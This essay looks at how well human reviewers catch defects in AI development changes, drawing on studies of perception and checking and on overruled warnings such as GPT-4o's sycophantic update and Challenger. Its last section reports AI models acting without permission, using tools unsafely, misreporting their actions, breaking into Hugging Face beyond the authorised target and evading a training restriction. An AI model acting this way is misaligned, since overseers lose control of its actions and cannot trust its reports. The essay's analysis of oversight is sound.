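People can adjust only to a prevalence they know about, so the effect depends on what they are told or can infer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this on a commercial platform where people label medical images for AI training. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. A third of the images came with feedback, and the rest were the ones the platform wanted labelled. Cancerous cells always appeared in 20% of the images to be labelled, while the researchers set the share among the feedback images at either 20% or 50%. They also had some participants answer yes or no and others give a probability.

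When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones, regardless of the form of their answers. When 50% of the feedback images were cancerous, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, even though the cells they labelled were no more likely to be cancerous. The misses also carried over into AI models. With the 20% feedback, labels that combined nine people's yes-or-no answers for each image still missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

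Feedback can also make the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, people in these studies are nearly always told that nothing was there, so they learn to expect nothing. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect for people who rarely find out whether they were right, including most reviewers of AI changes. Fleck and Mitroff still found the effect without giving feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to count milder cases as targets. A code reviewer who did this would start objecting to trivial flaws as serious ones became rare.

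### Attention that fades

People also miss more targets as they tire of watching, even if the targets appear just as often. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps, and to report the occasional double step. They watched for two hours and missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline a *vigilance decrement*.

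Mackworth's double steps lasted only a moment, so anyone whose mind had wandered could not look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks like this one from the reading of medical images, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on. A pull request also stays on the screen. At an AI company, the work most like Mackworth's test is watching a system while it runs, such as the round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers that xAI announced in May 2025. The person on duty may see each harmful answer only once, among a great many ordinary ones.

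Long spells of reading probably also make reviewers somewhat less reliable. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* repeats a recommendation that people inspect continuously for no more than two hours. The Lucent developers happened to keep to the same limit when they read code individually.

### Things that nobody was looking for

An alert person can look straight at something and not notice it because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* discusses the best-known medical example, an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe. Radiologists scrolled through CT images looking for small lung nodules, and most did not report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added to some of the images.

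Expertise does not necessarily help people notice the unexpected. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and asked people to compare the print with another. Professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen regard this as a sign of skill, because experts learn to filter out what doesn't matter to the task. That interpretation is reasonable here, since the gorilla has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. But missing something unexpected is a problem when it matters, as when a radiologist looking for nodules misses a tumour elsewhere in the image.

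Unlike the prevalence effect, this effect has a fairly direct parallel in code review. Braz and colleagues' volunteers missed the SQL injection more often when nobody had mentioned security. The remedies also differ, because a reviewer who is too reluctant to report errors needs a reason to lower her criterion, while one who isn't thinking about security needs to be told to. Such instructions can cover only errors that somebody has already thought of.

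### Evidence from airports and factories

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners looking for rare targets, citing Fishel and colleagues, who were reporters at ABC News. Their 2015 report relied on unnamed officials for the results of undercover tests by the US Department of Homeland Security. The department acknowledged the tests and ordered changes, but it did not publish the failure rate.

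Even if the leaked figure is right, it is poor evidence for the prevalence effect. The testers were trying to get forbidden items past the whole checkpoint, so a failure could be due to a scanner, a careless hand search or a screener who misread an image. The figure also lacks a false alarm rate and a comparison with tests in which threats were common. Experiments with screeners are more informative. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), US airport screeners are susceptible to the effect, as are radiologists and drivers looking for hazards. Airports insert artificial images of threats among those of real bags, partly to counter the effect.

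Researchers have studied inspection in factories for longer. See, Drury and colleagues (2017) write that inspectors typically make errors in 20% to 30% of cases, and that misses are much more common than false alarms. See (2014) gives the same range in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, which summarizes research since the 1950s for Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The 2017 paper takes its range from a single 1975 publication, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Error rates also vary widely by task. For the simplest decisions to accept or reject a part, the rate can be as low as 1 in 1,000. With liquid penetrant testing, which uses a dye to make surface cracks visible, inspectors in some studies found only about half of the defects.

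In See's own experiment, experienced inspectors examined 100 foil tabs from nuclear weapons components, spending about a minute on each. In the preliminary results, their accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others. Detection rates for the planted errors in the code-review experiments varied almost as widely, from 12% to 82%. A general error rate for inspectors is therefore about as uninformative as a general detection rate for reviewers. See concludes from the earlier research that no defect is found by every inspector. Companies also can't easily identify good inspectors in advance. A Sandia team that studied more than 1,000 airport screeners found no test or set of tests that explained more than 4% of the differences in their accuracy.

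These industrial figures confirm that trained people miss many defects in ordinary work, but they don't show whether rarity is the cause. Drury writes that when a production line has only about one defect per million items, inspection by people becomes ineffective, and engineers instead look for signs that the process has drifted.

### From images to code

One objection to applying this research to AI changes is that reading code requires reasoning, not visual search. A tool among toys is recognisable at a glance, but although the unchecked negative number in the holiday program was also visible, volunteers had to work out why it mattered. Some of the mechanisms clearly depend on the task. Reviewers are unlikely to approve a change in three seconds because a finger was already on the key, and they can usually withdraw their approval if they have second thoughts.

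Researchers have applied findings from one type of inspection to another before. A report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website uses studies of medical image reading to anticipate errors in ultrasonic inspection, because the two jobs involve similar images. That reason does not support applying mammography findings to pull request review, since a pull request does not resemble a mammogram.

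The code review experiments described earlier can't show whether reviewers miss more defects when defects are rare, because the researchers planted errors in every change. A direct test would give reviewers the same defective changes in two streams, one with many defects and one with few. To show each reviewer 20 defects at a prevalence of 2%, the researchers would need 1,000 changes, which would take each person 250 hours to read at 15 minutes per change. The blood-cell experiment comes closest to AI development because it measured the effect in people who produce training data, but they were judging images.

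The argument about the criterion applies whenever a reviewer has degrees of suspicion and must decide when to speak up, whether she is checking code or X-rays. If she believes that nearly all changes are sound, she has reason to dismiss a weak suspicion. The effect also appears outside visual search. Caruso and colleagues mention an experiment in which people compared unfamiliar faces and missed more mismatches when these were rare, though only if they received feedback. The size of the effect does not carry over, however, so the rise from 7% to 30% is of little use for estimating how many more defects a code reviewer would miss.

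It is also doubtful that defects in AI changes are as rare as cancer in breast screening, which finds it in 3 or 4 women per 1,000. Anthropic flagged issues in over 10% of its training environments, and the corrections to FrontierMath affected 42% of its problems. At such rates, a reviewer who examined the material thoroughly would find defects fairly often.

Particular types of defect can still be very rare, and their rarity may matter more than how common defects are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. If code reviewers behave similarly, they could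 be good at catching common mistakes and still overlook a grader that receives the model's chain of thought, a defect most of them will never have seen in a review.

Reviewers also respond to how rare they think defects are, and their estimate may be wrong. If the second reviewers of FrontierMath had based their suspicion of the next problem on how few errors they had found so far, they would have been far too trusting.

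## Whether a second reviewer helps

An obvious remedy when one reviewer misses too many defects is to add another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of defects. If the second also misses 40% of the defects the first missed, together they miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. A third reviewer who missed 40% of the remaining defects would reduce this to 6.4%.

This calculation assumes that the second reviewer reads the change, is as capable as the first, and is no more likely to miss a defect when the first has missed it. The last assumption, independence, can fail even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some defects are harder to notice than others. In one of the Java changes that Spadini and colleagues used, 88% of reviewers missed a null value and 18% missed a corner-case bug, an average of 53%. If misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss a defect 28% of the time (0.53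 × 0.53). But two people with these miss rates would both miss the null value 77% of the time and the corner-case bug 3% of the time, an average of 40%, because the second reviewer would mostly find the same easy bug as the first.

Reviewers also miss the same errors when they lack the same information, as probably happened with the Claude Code bug that passed several reviews. And reviewers can influence each other. Someone who knows that a careful colleague has approved a change has less reason to expect a defect in it.

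### How nuclear engineers count a checker

Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident have to decide how much protection a second person provides. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) gave these engineers estimates of how often a checker fails to detect someone else's error, which the table shows.

| Type of check | Errors missed |
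|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| Special check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check in which the checker takes a measurement | 1% |

These figures are expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. They took the 10% from an earlier study of reactor risk because they found no data that justified changing it, then doubled it for checks without written material and halved it for special checks. The factory inspectors had missed between 10% and 70% of defects, so 10% is at the optimistic end. Swain and Guttmann thought checkers in nuclear plants were less passive than factory inspectors and had a clearer idea of what to look for.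 Even so, they put the plausible range for a routine check with a checklist at 5% to 50%.

For two people in succession, the handbook distinguishes five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. If a checker working alone misses a share *N* of errors, the chance that she misses an error that the first person has already missed is

- low dependence: (1 + 19*N*) / 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6*N*) / 7
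- high dependence: (1 + *N*) / 2.

The formula for low dependence can be written as 1/20 + (19/20) × *N*. In one case out of 20, the second checker automatically misses the error that the first missed, and in the other 19 she does as well as she would alone. The second miss is automatic in one case out of seven at moderate dependence and in one out of two at high dependence. These fractions are conventions that make the levels usable, not measurements. The next table applies them to checkers who miss 10% of errors alone and to reviewers who miss 50%, a rate closer to the results of the code-review experiments.

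| Dependence | Second misses after a first miss (10% alone) | Both miss | Second misses after a first miss (50% alone) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% | 52.5% | 26% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% | 57% | 29% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% | 75% | 38% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 100% | 50% |

Dependence between checkers matters most when each checker is good. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their dependence is high, an engineer who assumes they are independent will underestimate the number of errors that escape both by a factor of 5.5. If each misses half, the factor is only 1.5. Even with high dependence, the second checker catches 45% of the errors the first one missed when their miss rates are 10%, and 25% when they are 50%.

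Swain and Guttmann also cite measured data from an experiment by Harris and Chaney with experienced inspectors at an electronics plant. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the second and third each found about another 15%. Further inspections found much less, and those after the sixth found practically nothing. If the inspections had been independent, with the same detection rate each time, the first two would have found 70% of the defects instead of 60%. Of every 100 defects, 55 remained after the first inspection, and the second missed 40 of those, or 73%. This miss rate lies between the 61% that the formulas give for moderate dependence and the 78% they give for high dependence.

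The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expected people to try less hard in ordinary work, where a second or third checker may think the task is pointless. For routine work, they therefore told analysts to assume that the second checker misses half of what the first missed, and to give no credit for a third. In the Lucent experiment on code inspection, teams of four reviewers found no more defects than teams of two, which fits this advice.

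Sometimes a second checker adds no protection. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an assembler had to tighten a part to a specified torque while an inspector watched. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own instructions and then read the meter on the wrench. Instead, he asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler watched the inspector instead of the meter and kept turning until the inspector told him it was fine. On paper, this check would catch nine errors in ten, but if the assembler had the wrong torque in mind, the inspector would approve it.

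### What makes two people miss the same thing

SPAR-H, a later method for estimating human error, borrows the handbook's levels of dependence. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) explains dependence by a shared mindset. An operator who closes the wrong valve because her hand slipped still understands the situation, and she is no more likely to make another error. If she closes it because she has misunderstood what is happening in the plant, her next actions will probably be wrong too, until new information changes her mind. A different crew doesn't guarantee independence, because people in the same organisation can share the same wrong idea.

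The same distinction applies to review. A typing error in a grader is a slip, and a second reader has another chance to catch it. But if the author writes in the pull request description that a change only affects logging, when it also alters the grader's input, every reviewer who starts from that description starts with the same misunderstanding. In that case, adding a reviewer who knows the grader helps more than adding another who works from the same description.

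Whaley and Kelly disagree with the handbook about whether to assume dependence by default. In the handbook, Swain and Guttmann analysed small steps, such as pressing a button or turning a switch, and expected analysts to justify any claim of independence. Whaley and Kelly consider dependence the exception between larger tasks, and want analysts to give a specific reason for assuming it. Two reviews of the same change are more like the handbook's case, since both reviewers look at the same lines for the same purpose, often with the same description.

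### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify the patient, the drug and the dose before they give certain high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. If the second check was the only difference, it caught about 29% of the errors that reached it, or roughly one error per 1,160 medicines. If each check took five minutes, a second nurse would spend almost 100 hours to prevent one error. The researchers who made the comparison questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

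Later research has not settled the question. Koyama and colleagues systematically reviewed the studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* makes a stronger claim, citing the same review as showing that double-checking is not effective. Most of the comparative studies did not define independent double-checking or did not examine how often nurses did it. If a study doesn't record what the second nurse did, a poor result could mean that independent checks don't work or that few nurses performed them.

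Comparisons between hospitals are even harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 units in Italy. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug. A partial check is unlikely to be more dangerous than none, so the result probably reflects other differences between the units, such as how willingly staff report errors.

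Westbrook and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of self-reporting by having observers follow nurses on children's wards. According to Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), the nurses carried out over 90% of the mandatory double checks, but only 1% of the checks were truly independent. Usually one nurse primed the other, for example by sharing the dose she had calculated and asking for confirmation. The second nurse then knew which answer to expect, like the inspector who asked the assembler for the torque.

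Westbrook and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between doses that were double-checked and doses that were not when the check was mandatory. When the check was optional, double-checked doses had fewer errors. This may be because nurses ask for an optional check when they have a real doubt and their colleague then takes it more seriously, but the nurses who ask could also be the more careful ones. The comparison for mandatory checks was fairly weak because nurses skipped so few of them. Only 1% of checks were independent, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether independent checks work.

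In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff in a simulated hospital room with planted hazards completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. They checked the dose most often, at 48%. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists frequent interruptions, a lack of available colleagues and a belief that the risk is low among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent. A company that counts approvals on its pull requests has the same problem, because an approval doesn't show what the reviewer read.

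### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening provides better evidence for a second reader. In England, two readers examine each mammogram and record their opinions. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, a step called *arbitration*. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records from 33 centres, covering about 805,000 women.

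The first readers alone would have recalled 4.8% of the women. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.2%, but arbitration reduced this to 4.1%. Only the second reader had flagged 627 (9%) of the 7,055 cancers that the centres detected. Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers than the first readers alone would have, and recalled fewer women.

Arbitration matters because without it, a second reviewer can reduce one type of error only by increasing another. Suppose two independent reviewers each notice 60% of defects and raise a false alarm on 5% of sound changes. If either can stop a change, they catch 84% of defects but also stop almost 10% of sound changes. If both have to object, false alarms nearly disappear, but they catch only 36% of defects. A third person who arbitrates only the disagreements can remove many of the false alarms and keep most of the extra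 detections, though she will sometimes overrule a correct objection.

The centres needed about 1,300 second readings to find each additional cancer, plus time for arbitration. The additional cancers were also smaller on average and more often at a non-invasive stage, so finding them may have helped patients less than their number suggests. The programme could measure all this because it recorded each reader's opinion and follow-up tests showed who had been right. When two nurses agree on a dose in conversation, nobody can tell afterwards whether the second would have caught an error by herself.

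### Checking separately and checking together

Nuclear operators use two easily confused procedures for checking each other's work. In *independent verification*, one operator sets a valve, for example, and another later goes to it separately and determines its position. The rationale in the US Department of Energy's standard (DOE 1993) is that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. In *concurrent dual verification*, the second person is present during the work and confirms each action as it happens.

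Operators check together when a separate check is impossible or would come too late. With some throttle valves, a verifier can confirm the setting only by watching a colleague make it. A jumper, a temporary electrical connection, can shut down critical equipment as soon as someone attaches it in the wrong place, so a later check can't prevent the shutdown. Even in these cases, both people identify the component separately before agreeing on what to do. This keeps some independence at the step where a shared mistake would do the most harm.

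For most other work, separate checking is better because the verifier doesn't follow the other person's reasoning. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a person who reads instructions aloud and also checks the colleague carrying them out misses half of the errors, compared with 10% for an ordinary check with a checklist. Separation is also easy to lose in practice. DOE (2014), a later handbook for people who assess the department's facilities, tells them to look for verifications that are "truly performed independently".

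Some changes to AI systems, such as edits to a system prompt, can wait until a colleague has read them alone. But an engineer who is about to delete data from a running database has reason to ask a colleague to watch, provided the colleague has worked out for herself which database the data should be deleted from.

### Whether an extra check can make things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could reduce security, for three reasons. A single fault can defeat several safeguards at once or turn one of them against the others, as when a new guard secretly works for the attackers (*common-mode error*). Each guard may leave the work to the others (*social shirking*). And people who feel better protected may take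 greater risks (*overcompensation*).

*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) discusses an example of shirking that didn't involve laziness. In 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq shot down two American helicopters that they had mistaken for Iraqi ones. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently. He couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly, so only one identification was actually made. Carroll attributes such failures to the gap between the logic people use to design a system and the logic others use to operate it.

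In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode errors could make the system less secure as guards were added, but overcompensation alone did not. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, not how real guards behave.

Code review is also safer than guarding in one respect, because an armed guard can attack the plant, while a reviewer who overlooks a defect does not usually add one. A cause that affects both reviewers can make the second one useless, but the company would normally be worse off than with one reviewer only if the extra review made people less careful.

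Two reviewers can do worse together than one alone if each becomes less careful, and the more dependent their misses are, the smaller the drop in care this takes. Suppose a single reviewer misses 40% of defects. If a second reviewer joins and their misses are independent, the pair does worse than the first reviewer alone only if each misses more than 63%, which would be a very large drop in effort. At high dependence, the pair does worse once each misses more than about 52%. It is much easier to imagine a reviewer who used to catch 60% of defects catching only 47% because she trusts her colleague to catch the rest.

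Authors could also become careless if they rely on reviewers. Swain and Guttmann considered this objection and called the idea that plants might be more reliable without checkers a misconception. If a checker catches nine errors in ten, the operator would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit, and Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in the work they studied. Their argument is weaker for code review. If a reviewer misses half of the defects, the benefit disappears when the author makes twice as many. Adding a second such reviewer at high dependence reduces the escaped defects from 50% to 38%, but that gain disappears if the author makes a third more defects than with one reviewer.

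### When a whole team is responsible

Experiments on shared responsibility among code reviewers are rare. Meta ran one because its engineers can ask a whole team to review a change without naming anyone, and each member may then assume that somebody else will do it (the *bystander effect*). Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, randomly divided 12,500 code authors into two groups. When an author in the first group asked only a team for a review, software also randomly assigned one of the three most suitable reviewers. In the second group, such requests went only to the team.

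Naming a person as the reviewer reduced the time that changes spent waiting for review or under review by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that they rushed. Changes that already had an individual reviewer did not take significantly longer, although one developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work.

The experiment shows that shared responsibility delays reviews, but not that reviewers overlook more defects, because Rigby and colleagues measured time and not the errors found. They also didn't test two named reviewers who each know that the other will read the change, which is where shirking would do the most damage. At Meta, a change can proceed as soon as one reviewer accepts it. Asking more people therefore doesn't create a second check, since a defect gets through if the first person to respond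 misses it.

At Mozilla, changes that more people had discussed were less likely to need a later fix, which is some evidence that additional reviewers help more than they harm. But those people had commented, so they had at least looked at the change, whereas a second approver may have relied on the first approval.

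## Warnings that were raised and overruled

A review can fail even after someone examines the change, notices a problem and reports it, because the people who decide on the release may go ahead anyway. Better reviewers wouldn't help in these cases, since the company already has the warning. The outcome depends on how much weight the decision-makers give the warning, especially when it rests on an impression and the measurements look good.

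Overruling a warning can be the right decision, because a company may reasonably accept a known drawback and many warnings are wrong. The public mostly hears about the warnings that were right, because people rarely investigate a release that went well despite a colleague's doubts. The cases below therefore show how organisations come to dismiss correct warnings, but not how often they do.

### The GPT-4o update

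OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, combined several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

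OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but focused mainly on harm done by malicious users. Expert staff talked with the model. In an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used it. None of these evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems.

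The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to launch because users had reacted well.

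OpenAI released the update to all users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as the wrong call.

OpenAI described this as partly a failure to notice the problem. The testers had sensed that something was wrong but hadn't identified the defect, and "slightly off" gave the decision-makers little to act on. But someone could have followed up on even this vague warning by asking the testers which answers had bothered them and then reading a few hundred more of the same type.

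A newspaper investigation suggests that the warning was more specific. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss this sycophancy. If these discussions took place before the launch, as the article reports, people at OpenAI had identified the problem in time.

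The two accounts could both be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but didn't put the word in their test reports. Neither source is neutral, since OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and some of the employees spoke anonymously. In both accounts, though, favourable user data outweighed the experts' doubts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version every day. The product team already judged ChatGPT's success by that measure, so it had a reason to want the result to be true.

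### How much a favourable test should count

The new reward signal trained the model to win users' approval, and the A/B test also measured their approval, so a model that had learned to flatter people could do well on both.

A favourable result should weaken a concern only if the test would probably have gone worse had the concern been justified. Suppose the decision-makers think there is a 25% chance that the testers are right and the update is sycophantic. If the test favours a share *s* of sound updates and a share *f* of sycophantic ones, then after a favourable result the chance that the testers are right is

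0.25 × f / (0.25 × f + 0.75 × s).

The table applies this formula to three invented tests.

| Sound updates the test favours | Sycophantic updates the test favours | Chance that the testers are right after a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 7% |
| 95% | 95% | 25% |
| 80% | 98% | 29% |

A test designed to detect sycophancy might resemble the top row, where a good result nearly rules out the concern. In the middle row, the result is irrelevant to the concern, however many users take part. In the bottom row, users prefer flattery, so a favourable result makes it slightly more likely that the testers are right. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, so its A/B test was probably closer to the lower two rows.

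### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber rings, called *O-rings*, had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed that evening from the participants' testimony.

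The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26 °F (−3 °C), while the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F (12 °C). In a teleconference with NASA, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said that cold rubber is harder and would take longer to seal the joint. After the flight at 53 °F, he had seen a lot of jet-black grease between the two rings, a sign that gas had got past the first. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 °F. Boisjoly replied that there was much more evidence of it on the colder flight, but he had no numbers to give when pressed for them. He had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since October. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53 °F.

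George Hardy of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, did not accept the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

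Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues couldn't prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that the managers recommended a launch because they had found the evidence on temperature inconclusive. If NASA had required proof that the joint would seal in the cold, the same evidence would have stopped the launch.

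NASA officials maintained that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Mulloy also cited two tests in which an O-ring had worked at 30 °F, but in a test device rather than a real joint. The data were thin, as Boisjoly admitted, but thin data are a reason to launch only if those who object have to prove that launching is unsafe.

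The two sides were also weighing different decisions. In an earlier call that day, Thiokol had suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy treated the engineers' advice as a new permanent criterion, proposed the night before a launch after 24 flights without it. He said that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April. A delay of months would be serious, but nobody had to settle the permanent rule that night to postpone one launch.

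Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice effectively gave the company a veto. Thiokol's managers, rather than the engineers who understood the joint, held that veto, and the Commission concluded that the managers withdrew the advice to accommodate a major customer. When a NASA manager then asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke up. The director of Marshall heard the next morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two organisations had resolved it. The officials above Marshall who approved the launch heard nothing about it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53 °F if he had had this information. At OpenAI, by contrast, the people who decided on the release knew about the testers' doubts and discounted them.

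### When an objection should block a release

Suppose that a company has 100 updates that have passed every measurement, and that 10 of them contain a serious defect that the measurements don't cover. Expert testers object to 6 of these 10 and to 18 of the 90 sound updates. If every objection blocks a release, the company prevents 6 harmful releases at the cost of 24 delays. This is worthwhile if a harmful release costs more than four times as much as a delay. More generally, if *p* is the chance that an objection is right, *H* the harm that blocking a faulty release would prevent and *D* the cost of a delay, blocking is worthwhile when

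p × H > D.

To estimate *p*, the company must record all objections, including those it overruled without harm. It will trust objectors too much if it remembers only the overruled warnings that turned out to be right, and too little if it treats every uneventful release as proof that the objectors were wrong. NASA had waived an O-ring launch constraint for six consecutive flights before Challenger's last, and each safe return could make the concern look exaggerated.

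If any objection can block a release, a large group of testers will block many sound updates. If 10 testers each object to 5% of sound updates, independently of one another, about 40% of sound updates will draw at least one objection. With 30 testers, about 79% will. The rule could also make testers less candid. A tester who knows that one remark will stop a launch may keep a weak suspicion to herself, and the company then loses information the rule was supposed to protect.

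A rule that lets only measured harm block a release avoids most of these false alarms and gives staff a clear result to point to when a deadline is close. But it ignores any problem that nobody has built a test for. Under this rule, OpenAI would have released the GPT-4o update even if every expert tester had objected to its flattery.

The measurement rule is better when the tests cover the concern and would have revealed it, or when the company can detect and reverse any harm quickly, for instance through a staged release. The objection rule is better when no test covers the concern, the harm would be severe or permanent, and the objectors are few and have often been right before. The objection rule was clearly better for the Challenger launch, since nobody can undo a launch and the engineers had first asked for a delay of hours.

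OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the company kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

A company can also delay a release after an objection until someone has run a test that could confirm the specific concern. This shifts the burden of proof without giving the objector a permanent veto. For GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to test for sycophancy, which was feasible because Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. A false alarm would have delayed the release by the time needed to run the test.

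After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It did not specify how many testers have to object, how sure they have to be, who decides, or who has to prove what when the evidence is unclear.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

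On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used external tools when doing so was unsafe, and failed to report its actions accurately, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It had improved in other respects and was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

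OpenAI based this decision on test results. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which notes that the original report did not name the evaluations. OpenAI already had tests for this type of behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. OpenAI had built another test after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In that test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

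With such tests in place, nobody had to defend a hunch against good numbers, so the decision is little evidence that OpenAI would keep its 2025 promise to block a launch based on an impression. The timing may also have made caution easier, because a few days earlier OpenAI had suspended much of the work on its most capable models after one of them got around a restriction on internet access during training.

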